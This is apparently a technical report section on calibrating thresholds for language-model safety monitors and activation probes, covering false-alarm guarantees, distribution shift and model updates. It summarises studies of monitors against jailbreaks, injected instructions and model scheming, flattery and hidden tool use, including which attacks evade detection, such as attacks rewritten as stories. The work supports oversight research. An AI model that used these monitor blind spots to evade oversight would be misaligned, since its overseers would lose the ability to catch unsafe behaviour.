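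These weights apply to rates, so the cost they imply per case depends on the base rate. The ratio of 10 corresponds to the slope in the cost-based rule. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, this ratio would imply that a missed attack costs about 100 times as much as a false alarm. If one in 10,000 were an attack, it would imply about 1,000 times as much. Kramár and colleagues do not give a base rate.

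They originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1. This produced fewer false alarms but what they describe as extremely high miss rates, so they raised the weight to 5. They published both sets of results, and the table shows the selected probe's errors.

| Test prompts | Error | Missed attacks weighted 5 | Weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Harmless long prompts | Flagged | 1.23% | 0.37% |
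| Short hard negatives | Flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Flagged | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Long attacks | Missed | 3.03% | 9.96% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Missed | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.41% | 7.67% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 42.46% | 69.61% |

With the lower weight, the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts fell by about two-thirds and the share of short attacks missed nearly doubled. The threshold may not account for all of the difference, because changing the weights can also change which of the 100 training runs has the lowest validation error.

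The weights also changed which detector looked best. With a weight of 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier, had a lower weighted test error than the selected probe, 2.04% against 2.64%. With a weight of 1, the probe had 0.88% and Flash 1.32%, although Flash's verdicts were exactly the same. (The published totals match the formula if one first averages the error rates within each of the three groups.)

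A weighted average can also hide a failure on one dataset. With a weight of 1, the ordinary attention probe missed 92% of long attacks, but its weighted error was 0.94%, close to that of the best probes, because it raised very few false alarms. Earlier in the project, when AlphaEvolve was searching for probe designs, the researchers had minimised the *largest* weighted error instead of the average, so a good result on one dataset could not compensate for a bad one on another. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 200 and missed attacks a weight of 4, so flagging 1% of ordinary prompts counted as much as missing half the attacks.

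Kramár and colleagues also tried comparing detectors using fixed limits on the false-positive rate. They found the results confusing, because a tiny change in that rate could move a detector from acceptable to unacceptable.

### Blocking, human review and logging

The consequences of a false alarm depend on what the system does next. Blocking denies an answer to a user who did nothing wrong. Human review takes time and exposes a private conversation to the reviewer. Logging uses some storage and leaves a record that someone might later misuse. The benefit of a correct flag also depends on the response, since blocking can prevent the harm while logging only helps an investigator afterwards. If a correct flag brings a benefit $b$ and a false alarm does harm $c$, flagging is worthwhile when the probability $p$ that the output is unsafe satisfies $p > c/(b+c)$.

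The next table uses invented ratios of benefit to cost to show how far apart the thresholds can be for one detector. It assumes the same normally distributed scores and the same 100 unsafe responses in 100,000.

| Action | Benefit ÷ cost | Flag above probability | Unsafe flagged | Safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 20 | 4.8% | 17 | 156 |
| Review | 200 | 0.5% | 58 | 3,560 |
| Log | 10,000 | 0.01% | 98 | 56,000 |

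Logging more than half of all traffic to catch 98 of the 100 unsafe responses may be reasonable, but blocking that much would make the service useless. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* similarly says that more false alarms can be acceptable when an alarm prompts a call back to the customer before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call.

When people review the flagged responses, the threshold often depends more on the number of reviewers than on the costs of errors. At three minutes each, the roughly 3,600 flags in the table would take about 180 hours of work a day. If the team can handle 200 flags a day, the operator can set the threshold at the score that only the top 0.2% of recent traffic exceeds, which requires no labels. In the example, those 200 flags would include about 18 of the unsafe responses. The number of flags stays near 200 even if attacks become more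 common, so reviewers would notice the increase only because more of their flags turned out to be correct.

An operator can justify a much lower threshold if flagged cases go to a second, automatic classifier, because a false alarm then uses only some extra computation. McKenzie and colleagues consider false-positive rates of 20% to 40% reasonable for this kind of internal flagging, and their probes had far higher recall at those rates than at 1%. An operator can also apply several thresholds to the same score, for instance by logging every response above the lowest, sending those above the middle one to a reviewer, and blocking only those above the highest.

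## How much data a guaranteed false-alarm rate needs

An operator who limits false alarms sets the threshold from a finite set of safe cases, and a different set would give a different threshold. With 1,000 safe cases and a 1% limit, the rule in the previous section sets the threshold at the eleventh-highest score. Exactly 1% of those 1,000 cases score higher, but the share of new safe cases that score higher depends on which 1,000 were sampled. Across many such sets, the true false-positive rate would average 1.1% and exceed 1% about 58% of the time.

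Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed this in a simulation. They drew 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 cases, about half of them safe, from the same two normal distributions as the earlier example, with means of 0 and 2. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the measured false-positive rate within 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

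### Using the highest safe score

A stricter threshold can come with a guarantee. Suppose an operator scores $m$ safe cases that are independent of each other and of the training data, and uses the highest score as the threshold. Let $t_\alpha$ be the score that a share $\alpha$ of all safe traffic exceeds. The true false-positive rate is above $\alpha$ only if the threshold lies below $t_\alpha$, which requires all $m$ scores to lie below it. Each does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so the chance of breaking the limit is $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that chance at or below $\delta$, the operator needs

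$$(1-\alpha)^m \le \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

| Limit on the false-positive rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Tong and colleagues derive the same formula, but their text swaps the 29 and the 45. At 95% confidence, a false-alarm limit of $\alpha$ needs roughly $3/\alpha$ safe cases, so a limit ten times as strict needs ten times as many. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number needed by only about half. McKenzie and colleagues' tests include 43 low-stakes doctor–patient dialogues, too few to guarantee even a 5% limit at 95% confidence.

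With more than the minimum, the operator can use a lower threshold. The $r$-th highest score qualifies if there is at most a probability $\delta$ that fewer than $r$ of the $m$ scores exceed $t_\alpha$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{r-1} \binom{m}{j}\, \alpha^j (1-\alpha)^{m-j} \le \delta$$

For 1,000 safe cases and a 1% limit, this rule sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the eleventh-highest. The next table applies the rule at 95% confidence to the example with normally distributed scores.

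| Safe cases | Threshold for a 1% limit | Average true false-positive rate | Recall at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | Highest score | 0.33% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 5th highest | 0.50% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 84th highest | 0.84% | 35% |
| Unlimited | Exact 1% point | 1.00% | 37% |

With few safe cases, an operator who wants the guarantee will miss more unsafe outputs. Wrong labels add to these misses, because unsafe cases mislabeled as safe tend to have high scores, which push the threshold up. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that the standard rule sets the threshold too high when labels are noisy, and corrects for this by choosing a lower-ranked score as the threshold.

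Similar arithmetic applies to a threshold that is already fixed. According to *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), observing no errors in 100 cases gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the true error rate at 90% confidence. Five errors in 500 cases, an observed rate of 1%, give an upper bound of 1.8%.

The guarantee does not cover recall. A detector that scores cases at random can have the same guarantee from the same 59 safe cases. Guaranteeing recall requires unsafe cases. With 59 of them, the operator can set the threshold at the lowest unsafe score and be 95% confident of missing at most 5% of new unsafe cases. In the normal example, that threshold would typically be about −0.27 and would flag about 61% of safe cases.

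### Neyman–Pearson classification and conformal risk control

Tong and colleagues' approach, *Neyman–Pearson classification*, keeps one type of error below a limit with high probability and makes the other as rare as possible within that constraint. It works with any classifier that produces scores, including support vector machines.

*Conformal risk control* makes a weaker promise and needs less data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit the average error over repeated draws of the calibration set, which is the set of cases used to choose the threshold. For false alarms, their rule picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

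$$\frac{k+1}{m+1} \le \alpha$$

where $k$ is the number of the $m$ safe cases that score above it. To see why this works, add a new safe case to the other $m$. If every ordering of the $m+1$ cases is equally likely, the new one has a probability of $(k+1)/(m+1)$ of ranking among the top $k+1$, which is what it takes to exceed the threshold.

| | Neyman–Pearson rule, 95% confidence | Conformal risk control |
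|---|---|---|
| Promise | For at least 95% of calibration sets, the true rate is within the limit | The true rate is within the limit on average over calibration sets |
| Assumption | Old and new safe cases are independent draws from one distribution | Old and new safe cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely |
| Fewest safe cases for limits of 5%, 1% and 0.1% | 59, 299, 2,995 | 19, 99, 999 |
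| Threshold from 1,000 safe cases at a 1% limit | 5th highest score | 10th highest score |
| Chance that its true rate is above 1% | 3% | 46% |

The last row assumes independent cases. An operator who sets one threshold and keeps it for a year has drawn only one calibration set, so a low average false-alarm rate over other possible sets doesn't help much if theirs gives a high one. A guarantee on the average makes more sense for a company that sets separate thresholds for hundreds of products and cares about the total number of false alarms.

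Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent draws, because exchangeable cases can still depend on each other, for example if they all share some unknown influence. Gao points out that exchangeability alone is therefore not enough for the high-probability guarantee.

Conformal risk control can limit other errors too, provided they are bounded and move in only one direction as the threshold rises. The false-positive rate never increases with the threshold, but precision can rise or fall. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the actual error can exceed the limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof works without this condition if the procedure is stable, which roughly means that adding or removing one case has little effect.

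In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of guarantee on monitors that check an answer or conversation repeatedly and raise an alarm the first time the score crosses the threshold. False alarms stayed within the limits under both guarantees. On mathematics problems, where "unsafe" meant incorrect, recall was higher under the average guarantee than under the high-probability one. Recall also depended heavily on the quality of the scores. With Llama Guard's probabilities, it stayed below 80% on conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming data, while a model fine-tuned to judge harmfulness token by token came close to 100% on the dataset it was trained for.

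### What counts as one case

False alarms build up over repeated checks of a task just as they do over the tokens of a long text. With $n$ independent checks, each with a false-positive rate $p$, a safe task has a $1-(1-p)^n$ chance of at least one false alarm. For $p = 5\%$:

| Checks per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks with a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

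Checks on the same task are rarely independent, so the per-check false-alarm rate alone does not determine how many users the system interrupts. With ten checks per task and a 5% false-alarm rate per check, the share of safe tasks with a false alarm can range from 5%, if all ten checks always agree, to 50%, if no task ever has more than one false alarm.

The remedy is to choose a *unit of alarm*, take the highest score within each safe unit, and apply the rank rule to those maxima. The unit of alarm is whatever the false-alarm limit applies to. If it is a task, each safe task contributes one score, whether it has two checks or twenty.

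Counting the checks separately would also exaggerate the amount of data. Suppose an operator runs six safe tasks ten times each, and all the attempts at a task get the same score. The operator has 60 scores, but only six are independent, and running the same tasks more times would not add any. The chance that the highest score is too low to meet a 5% limit is therefore $0.95^6$, or 74%. With 60 independent scores, which would be enough data for that limit, the chance would be $0.95^{60}$, or 5%.

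*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies the rank rule to whole runs of an agent, aiming to stop runs that will end in a wrong answer. It found that setting the threshold to the desired false-alarm rate did not reliably achieve that rate, even after calibrating the probabilities with isotonic regression. This is because a calibrated probability describes how often runs with a given score fail, while the false-alarm rate is how often successful runs are flagged.

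The choice of score affects how many failures a guaranteed threshold can catch. On a question-answering dataset with a 40% limit, Sadhuka and colleagues' rank rule caught 36% of failures when applied to the judging model's latest score and 78% when applied to an estimated density ratio for the entire history of scores. Both versions stayed within the limit. Schirmer and colleagues later found a smaller difference. The density-ratio method caught more unsafe red-teaming conversations, while a plain threshold caught more in the other harmfulness dataset. The plain threshold also caught failures earlier, but this comparison counts only the failures each method caught, so a method that also catches late failures looks slower.

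A monitor can also meet its false-alarm limit by never raising an alert. *PrefixGuard* (2026) sorts agents' partial runs into a small number of risk levels to warn of failures. With a 10% limit on false alarms, its monitor raised no alerts in 25 of 48 experimental runs, which included three random seeds per experiment. Successful agents had reached the highest risk level so often that alerting at that level would have exceeded the limit. The original code also mishandled ties by comparing scores at too low a numerical precision. It counted some scores equal to the threshold as above it, which inflated both false alarms and recall.

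### Gao's test of four monitors

Gao's audit, which supplied three of the detectors compared in the previous section, combined these ideas in four settings. The positive class differs between settings and is not always unsafe behaviour. AgentDojo tests tool-using agents against instructions that attackers plant in the data a tool returns. ST-WebAgentBench tests agents that operate web applications, here the customer-management program SuiteCRM.

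| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Unit of alarm | Safe units for calibration | Threshold, 5% limit | Threshold, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Whether an input is high-stakes | One input | 69 | Highest | 3rd highest |
| Refusals | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse | One request | 372 | 12th highest | 28th highest |
| AgentDojo | Whether the agent will carry out a planted instruction | One case with ten attempts | 100 | 2nd highest | 5th highest |
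| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether the agent will fail its task | One task template | 23 | None | None |

Gao trained each monitor on one group of units and set its threshold on another, using the rank rule at 95% confidence. A monitor raised an alarm only if a score was strictly above the threshold. When an AgentDojo case had both safe and unsafe attempts, the highest score among the safe attempts counted towards the false-positive rate, and the highest among the unsafe ones counted towards recall.

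The "combined" monitors below use both activations and information visible in the text. Each pair of percentages gives the false-positive rate on test data, then recall.

| Monitor | AUROC | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, text only | 0.940 | 0.3% / 38% | 5.0% / 67% |
| High-stakes inputs, combined | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| Refusals, text only | 0.899 | 4.7% / 61% | 11.8% / 74% |
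| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| AgentDojo, text only | 0.786 | 2.7% / 5% | 20.0% / 58% |
| AgentDojo, last-token activation | 0.803 | 0% / 5% | 18.7% / 53% |
| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 0% / 3% | 20.0% / 58% |
| AgentDojo, mean activation | 0.922 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activation | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

Activations clearly helped in the first two settings at the 5% limit. At 10%, the gain on high-stakes inputs was 7.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.9 to 22.1, so it could be due to chance. In AgentDojo, adding activations to the text did not help.

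The AgentDojo monitor that averages the activations over the whole request has an AUROC of 0.922, but it caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% limit and only four at the 10% limit. The other AgentDojo AUROCs come from whole cases instead of single attempts, so they are not directly comparable with this one.

The number of attempts per case made a large difference. Gao later repeated the analysis with fewer attempts, setting new thresholds each time. At the 5% limit, the text-only monitor caught 5 of 14 positive cases with one attempt, 3 of 33 with five and 2 of 38 with ten. The counts are small, but they show why a result for one attempt does not carry over to a system that retries.

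ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 safe calibration units, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit on false alarms or the 59 needed for a 5% limit, so Gao's procedure set the threshold to infinity. The monitor could then raise no alarms at all, so recall was not tested, and Gao rightly does not count the lack of false alarms as a success. Row counts can be misleading here, since the 2,237 scored moments in the test set came from only 28 safe task templates plus the unsafe ones.

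Gao had planned for at least 40 positive cases in AgentDojo and got 38. None of the 38 were caught, but at 95% confidence the true recall could be as high as about 9%, which is still poor. The two agent settings used one layer of a single 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo included only one kind of attack. Gao analysed the other two settings after seeing earlier results on them. In the refusal setting, 207 of the 969 test requests had also appeared in the training data, although recall at the 5% limit was still 71% on the 762 unseen ones. The study did not measure the costs of reviewing or blocking. Its four settings are not a random sample, so it cannot show how often such monitors fail in general.

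An average guarantee also doesn't limit the false-alarm rate within each group of tasks. At the 5% limit, the text-only monitor raised two false alarms in AgentDojo, both on tasks in the workplace chat program Slack. Its false-alarm rate was 14% on Slack tasks and 2.7% overall. Guaranteeing a limit for each group would require enough safe cases from each group.

The 10% limit did not hold in AgentDojo. Based on the calibration data, the last-token monitor's false-positive rate was at most 8.9% with 95% confidence, but the monitor flagged 14 of 75 safe test cases, or 18.7%. The text-only and combined monitors each flagged 15, or 20.0%. If calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%, and Gao concludes that the distributions differed. The cases may also have been less independent than the calculation assumes,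 because several can share a user task. Gao kept user tasks separate between calibration and test but counted individual cases.

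## When inputs or the model change

The 10% limit probably failed in AgentDojo because the calibration cases did not resemble the test cases. A deployed detector has the same problem whenever users bring new topics, languages or attacks, and a probe also has it when the developer replaces the monitored model. New inputs can make a classifier rank cases badly. A new model version may barely change the ranking but shift the scores relative to the threshold, which changes the false-positive rate even though the detector is the same.

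### Shortcuts learned from familiar data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained support vector machines on the last-layer activation of a prompt's last token. Each training set combined up to 500 harmful prompts from one public collection with up to 500 harmless ones from another. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

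They then tested the classifiers on other collections. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The new test prompts were harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and ordinary instructions from Dolly. Each test collection contains only one class, so accuracy on HarmBench or AdvBench is the same as recall, and the error rate on Dolly is a false-positive rate.

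| Monitored model | Harmful training prompts | Accuracy on familiar data | HarmBench recall | AdvBench recall | Dolly false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
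| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |

For six of the seven models tested, detectors trained on ForbiddenQuestions had a recall on HarmBench that was lower than their false-positive rate on Dolly. Flagging prompts at random would have done better, so changing the threshold would probably not have fixed these detectors. Detection was worse on the larger Llama model than on the smaller one.

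Even a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the same kind of test with familiar data, mostly above 95%. This does not prove that the probes relied on the same words, so Wang and colleagues also changed the prompts.

They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". A detector of harmfulness should pass all of these prompts, but the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them, depending on the model and the data. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions. The share of AdvBench prompts flagged fell from 79% to 4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 76% to 17% for Gemma-3-4B. The meaning was supposed to stay the same, so the phrasing seems to account for most of the difference. (Some substitutions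 were nonsense, because the instructions asked for similar-sounding words, and paraphrasing may have tidied these up.)

Single words also caused false positives. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. They found similar failures in the first, middle and last layers, in models with and without instruction training, and with logistic regression or a small neural network in place of the support vector machine. But all these variants were trained on the same narrow data. The harmless examples were ordinary instructions, with no hard negatives, so training didn't penalize a classifier for flagging everything phrased like an attack. The experiments show that near-perfect accuracy on such data isn't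 evidence that a detector works, but they don't show that classifiers trained on better data would fail too.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models' own answers were correct for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four collections.

### Broader training data and better pooling

A probe is less likely to learn a shortcut if the shortcut does not reliably predict the label in the training data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested this with a different label, whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. At every layer examined, ordinary linear probes misclassified more than 94% of real-use prompts in a benchmark-like format as tests. Probes trained on paired examples, in which format and context varied independently, learned to recognise the context. For a safety label, matched pairs and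 hard negatives make shortcuts unreliable in the same way.

Training on many collections also helps. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used 13 collections of jailbreaks, planted instructions and ordinary chat, and always tested on a collection left out of training. Their linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.81 on HarmBench, which is far better than chance but well short of what probes achieve on familiar data. Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model caught at most 29% of HarmBench while flagging 14% of harmless instructions, though the two studies differ in layers and metrics. David and Fomin cite earlier work in which AUROC was 0.08 to 0.16 lower on left-out collections than in ordinary cross-validation.

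Their own method uses the model's ability to classify a prompt when asked. The system adds a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its response by labeling the input malicious or benign. The probe uses the activation at the end of this instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so the answer the user receives does not change. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points out of 100, on nine held-out datasets that contain harmful prompts.

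| Text added after the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| "Read the message carefully" | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as the real ones, so most of the gain comes from asking for a classification at all, but naming the real classes improved recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The Qwen probes had little room to improve, and David and Fomin, who work for the security company Zenity, claim no effect specific to classification for that model. They also don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

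The added instruction also helped probes that pool many tokens, whether by attention, the maximum or the mean. Pooling itself also affects how probes perform on unfamiliar data, as Kramár and colleagues found when they gave their Gemini probes long prompts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports a smaller benefit from pooling when the content changes. Its probes for high-stakes conversations scored 0.885 to 0.996 on familiar data, where 1 is perfect, but all scored 0.20 to 0.28 lower on a collection of conversations from Anthropic. Probes that used every token scored 0.737 to 0.774 on that collection and those that used only the last token scored about 0.69, so pooling recovered at most a third of the loss. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe, trained on a 70-billion-parameter model, reached about 0.96 on the same collection, so the choice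 of model may matter more than pooling.

### Flagging unfamiliar conversations

Developers cannot collect examples of failures that nobody has foreseen, but they can add a second detector that measures how much a conversation differs from the training data. This detector can flag very unusual conversations even if the safety classifier does not. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MOOD to test this idea.

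Existing guard models have trained on so much safety data that it is hard to test them on a kind of failure they haven't seen. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on 85,164 labelled conversations from which they had excluded seven kinds of failure. The main guard is a version of Gemma 2 9B that gives each conversation a score. They set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of safe conversations from the same source as the training data.

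They then added two measures of unfamiliarity. *Perplexity* is high when a language model trained on the safe conversations finds the text improbable, averaged over its tokens. The Mahalanobis distance, used earlier to compare a text with two class means, here measures how far the guard's last-layer activation lies from those of the safe training conversations. The combined score is

$$S = S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda\, S_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

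Feng and colleagues chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they needed no examples of the new failures. The table gives recall for each failure, and its last row gives the share of safe Swahili conversations flagged.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
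| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| **Average of the seven new failures** | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
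| **Safe Swahili flagged** | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

The guard's recall falls from 91% on familiar failures to 31% on new ones, and the best combination recovers about eight points. In Feng and colleagues' own averages, which also include the familiar unsafe conversations, adding both detectors raised recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. Doubling the guard's permitted false-positive rate to 2%, without the detectors, raised it nearly as much, to 44.1%. But adding the detectors takes much less compute than using a larger guard. On the seven new failures, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen guard with both detectors averaged 29.9%, slightly more than the 28.5% of a 32-billion-parameter one without them.

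None of the combinations works for deception about tools or for insecure code. Perplexity misses a false claim about a tool because only a few tokens are unusual and averaging dilutes them. A mean-pooled probe misses a short request in a long prompt for the same reason.

The Mahalanobis version flagged nearly all the Swahili conversations as unfamiliar, although they are machine translations of safe English ones. If 2% of a service's safe traffic were in Swahili and the rest were familiar, that detector's overall false-positive rate would rise from 1% to about 3%. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the distance cut the false-positive rate on Swahili to 7.6%, with no loss of average recall. But someone first has to notice the new group of users and check that their conversations are safe. The guard's own 0% false-positive rate on Swahili is hard to interpret,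 because the benchmark has no unsafe Swahili conversations to distinguish it from a guard that never flagged Swahili conversations.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether more varied training data would make the extra detector unnecessary. They trained a guard on the original data plus six of the seven failures and measured recall on the seventh. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, recall rose from 14% to 70% on scheming and from 27% to 44% on jailbreaks, but only from 0% to 0.3% on insecure code.

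Some of this improvement could come from similar failures in the test sets, such as the two kinds of tool deception. To check, the researchers trained separate guards, each with one addition, and counted a case as caught if any guard flagged it. This caught 36% of scheming cases, so training on all six together clearly helped. It caught 46% of jailbreaks, slightly more than the guard trained on everything. The comparison favours the separate guards because each may raise false alarms on 1% of familiar traffic, and these can add up. Even so, varied data gave a large benefit for only some kinds of failure.

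### The same threshold on an updated model

A new version of a model computes different activations for the same text. The operator may keep the old probe, especially if it still ranks prompts well. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested unchanged linear probes on updated versions of two open models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, reduced it by that much in 43%. Probes for personal information degraded most and those for refusals least. Retraining the probes on the new activations recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the model still represented the distinction but in a slightly different direction.

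A stable AUROC does not mean that the threshold still works. Suppose the scores of safe texts follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and the operator sets the threshold $T$ for a 1% false-positive rate, at $\mu_0 + 2.33\,\sigma_0$. After an update, the mean is $\mu_1$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_1$. The new false-positive rate is

$$F = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T - \mu_1}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

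where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. If the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, the fraction is $(2.33 - 0.5)/1.2 = 1.52$, and $F$ is 6.4%.

The next table adds unsafe texts, whose scores have a mean of 2 before the update, as in the earlier examples. Each update applies the same rule to every score, such as changing $f$ to $1.2f + 0.5$. The order of the scores stays the same, so AUROC is 0.92 in every row.

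| Change to every score | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 37% |
| Add 0.5 | 3.4% | 57% |
| Multiply by 1.2 | 2.6% | 52% |
| Multiply by 1.2, then add 0.5 | 6.4% | 68% |
| Subtract 0.5 | 0.2% | 20% |

The update moves the operating point along an unchanged ROC curve. If 100 of 100,000 daily responses are unsafe, the 6.4% row corresponds to about 6,400 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. The last row may be more dangerous, because the detector misses 80 of the 100 unsafe responses instead of 63, and the operator sees only that alarms have become rarer.

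An update changes the rate by a larger factor when the threshold is strict, because a strict threshold lies further out in the tail. The same update that raises a 1% rate to 6.4%, a factor of 6.4, would raise a 5% rate to 17%, a factor of 3.4.

### What public updates did to a 1% threshold

In the preprint *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect on 16 public updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 comparisons. For each comparison, they trained a logistic regression probe on the old model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts, averaged over tokens. They set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, then applied the same probe and threshold to the new model. They repeated the choice of threshold on 1,000 random splits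 of the harmless prompts to reduce the influence of any one sample.

The table shows six of the comparisons. A *base* model has only learned to predict text, and an *instruct* model has had further training to follow instructions.

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Recall, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
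| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first instruction training | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

The largest rise in the false-positive rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%, in the first row. The ratio of 17.4 is an average over the random divisions, so it differs from the ratio of those two averages. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 comparisons. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of them, and recall rose in all ten. In the update from v0.1 to v0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the false-positive rate fell by about 95% and recall halved, although AUROC fell by only 0.004.

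The changes mostly match the formula. Before collecting scores for the second half of the study, Shire and Kim predicted that the mean and standard deviation of the safe scores would account for the change. Using both gave the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer, but in only 77% of the 22 combinations where the rate had moved substantially. Using only the shift in the mean lowered the figure for all 63 combinations to 73.0%, so the change in spread matters too.

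The study has two phases with quite different results. In the first, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second, it doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. Most first-phase updates turned a base model into an instruct model, while nearly all second-phase updates started from a model that already followed instructions. But the phases also differ in other ways:

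| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Raw prompt | Instruct models receive their usual chat format |
| Tokens averaged | All | The user's message only |
| Safe prompts behind the threshold | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Data | Mostly Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix |
| Choice of updates | No written rule | Rule fixed in advance |

The difference in counts therefore cannot show that the kind of update was responsible, but Shire and Kim cite an anonymous concurrent study in which updates to an already instruction-trained model moved the threshold less than updates to a base model. Few operators would run a live probe on a base model, so the second phase is closer to normal use. Three changes in nine is still too many to ignore. In three of the nine, the text given to the model also changed, because the new version came with a different chat format or default instructions.

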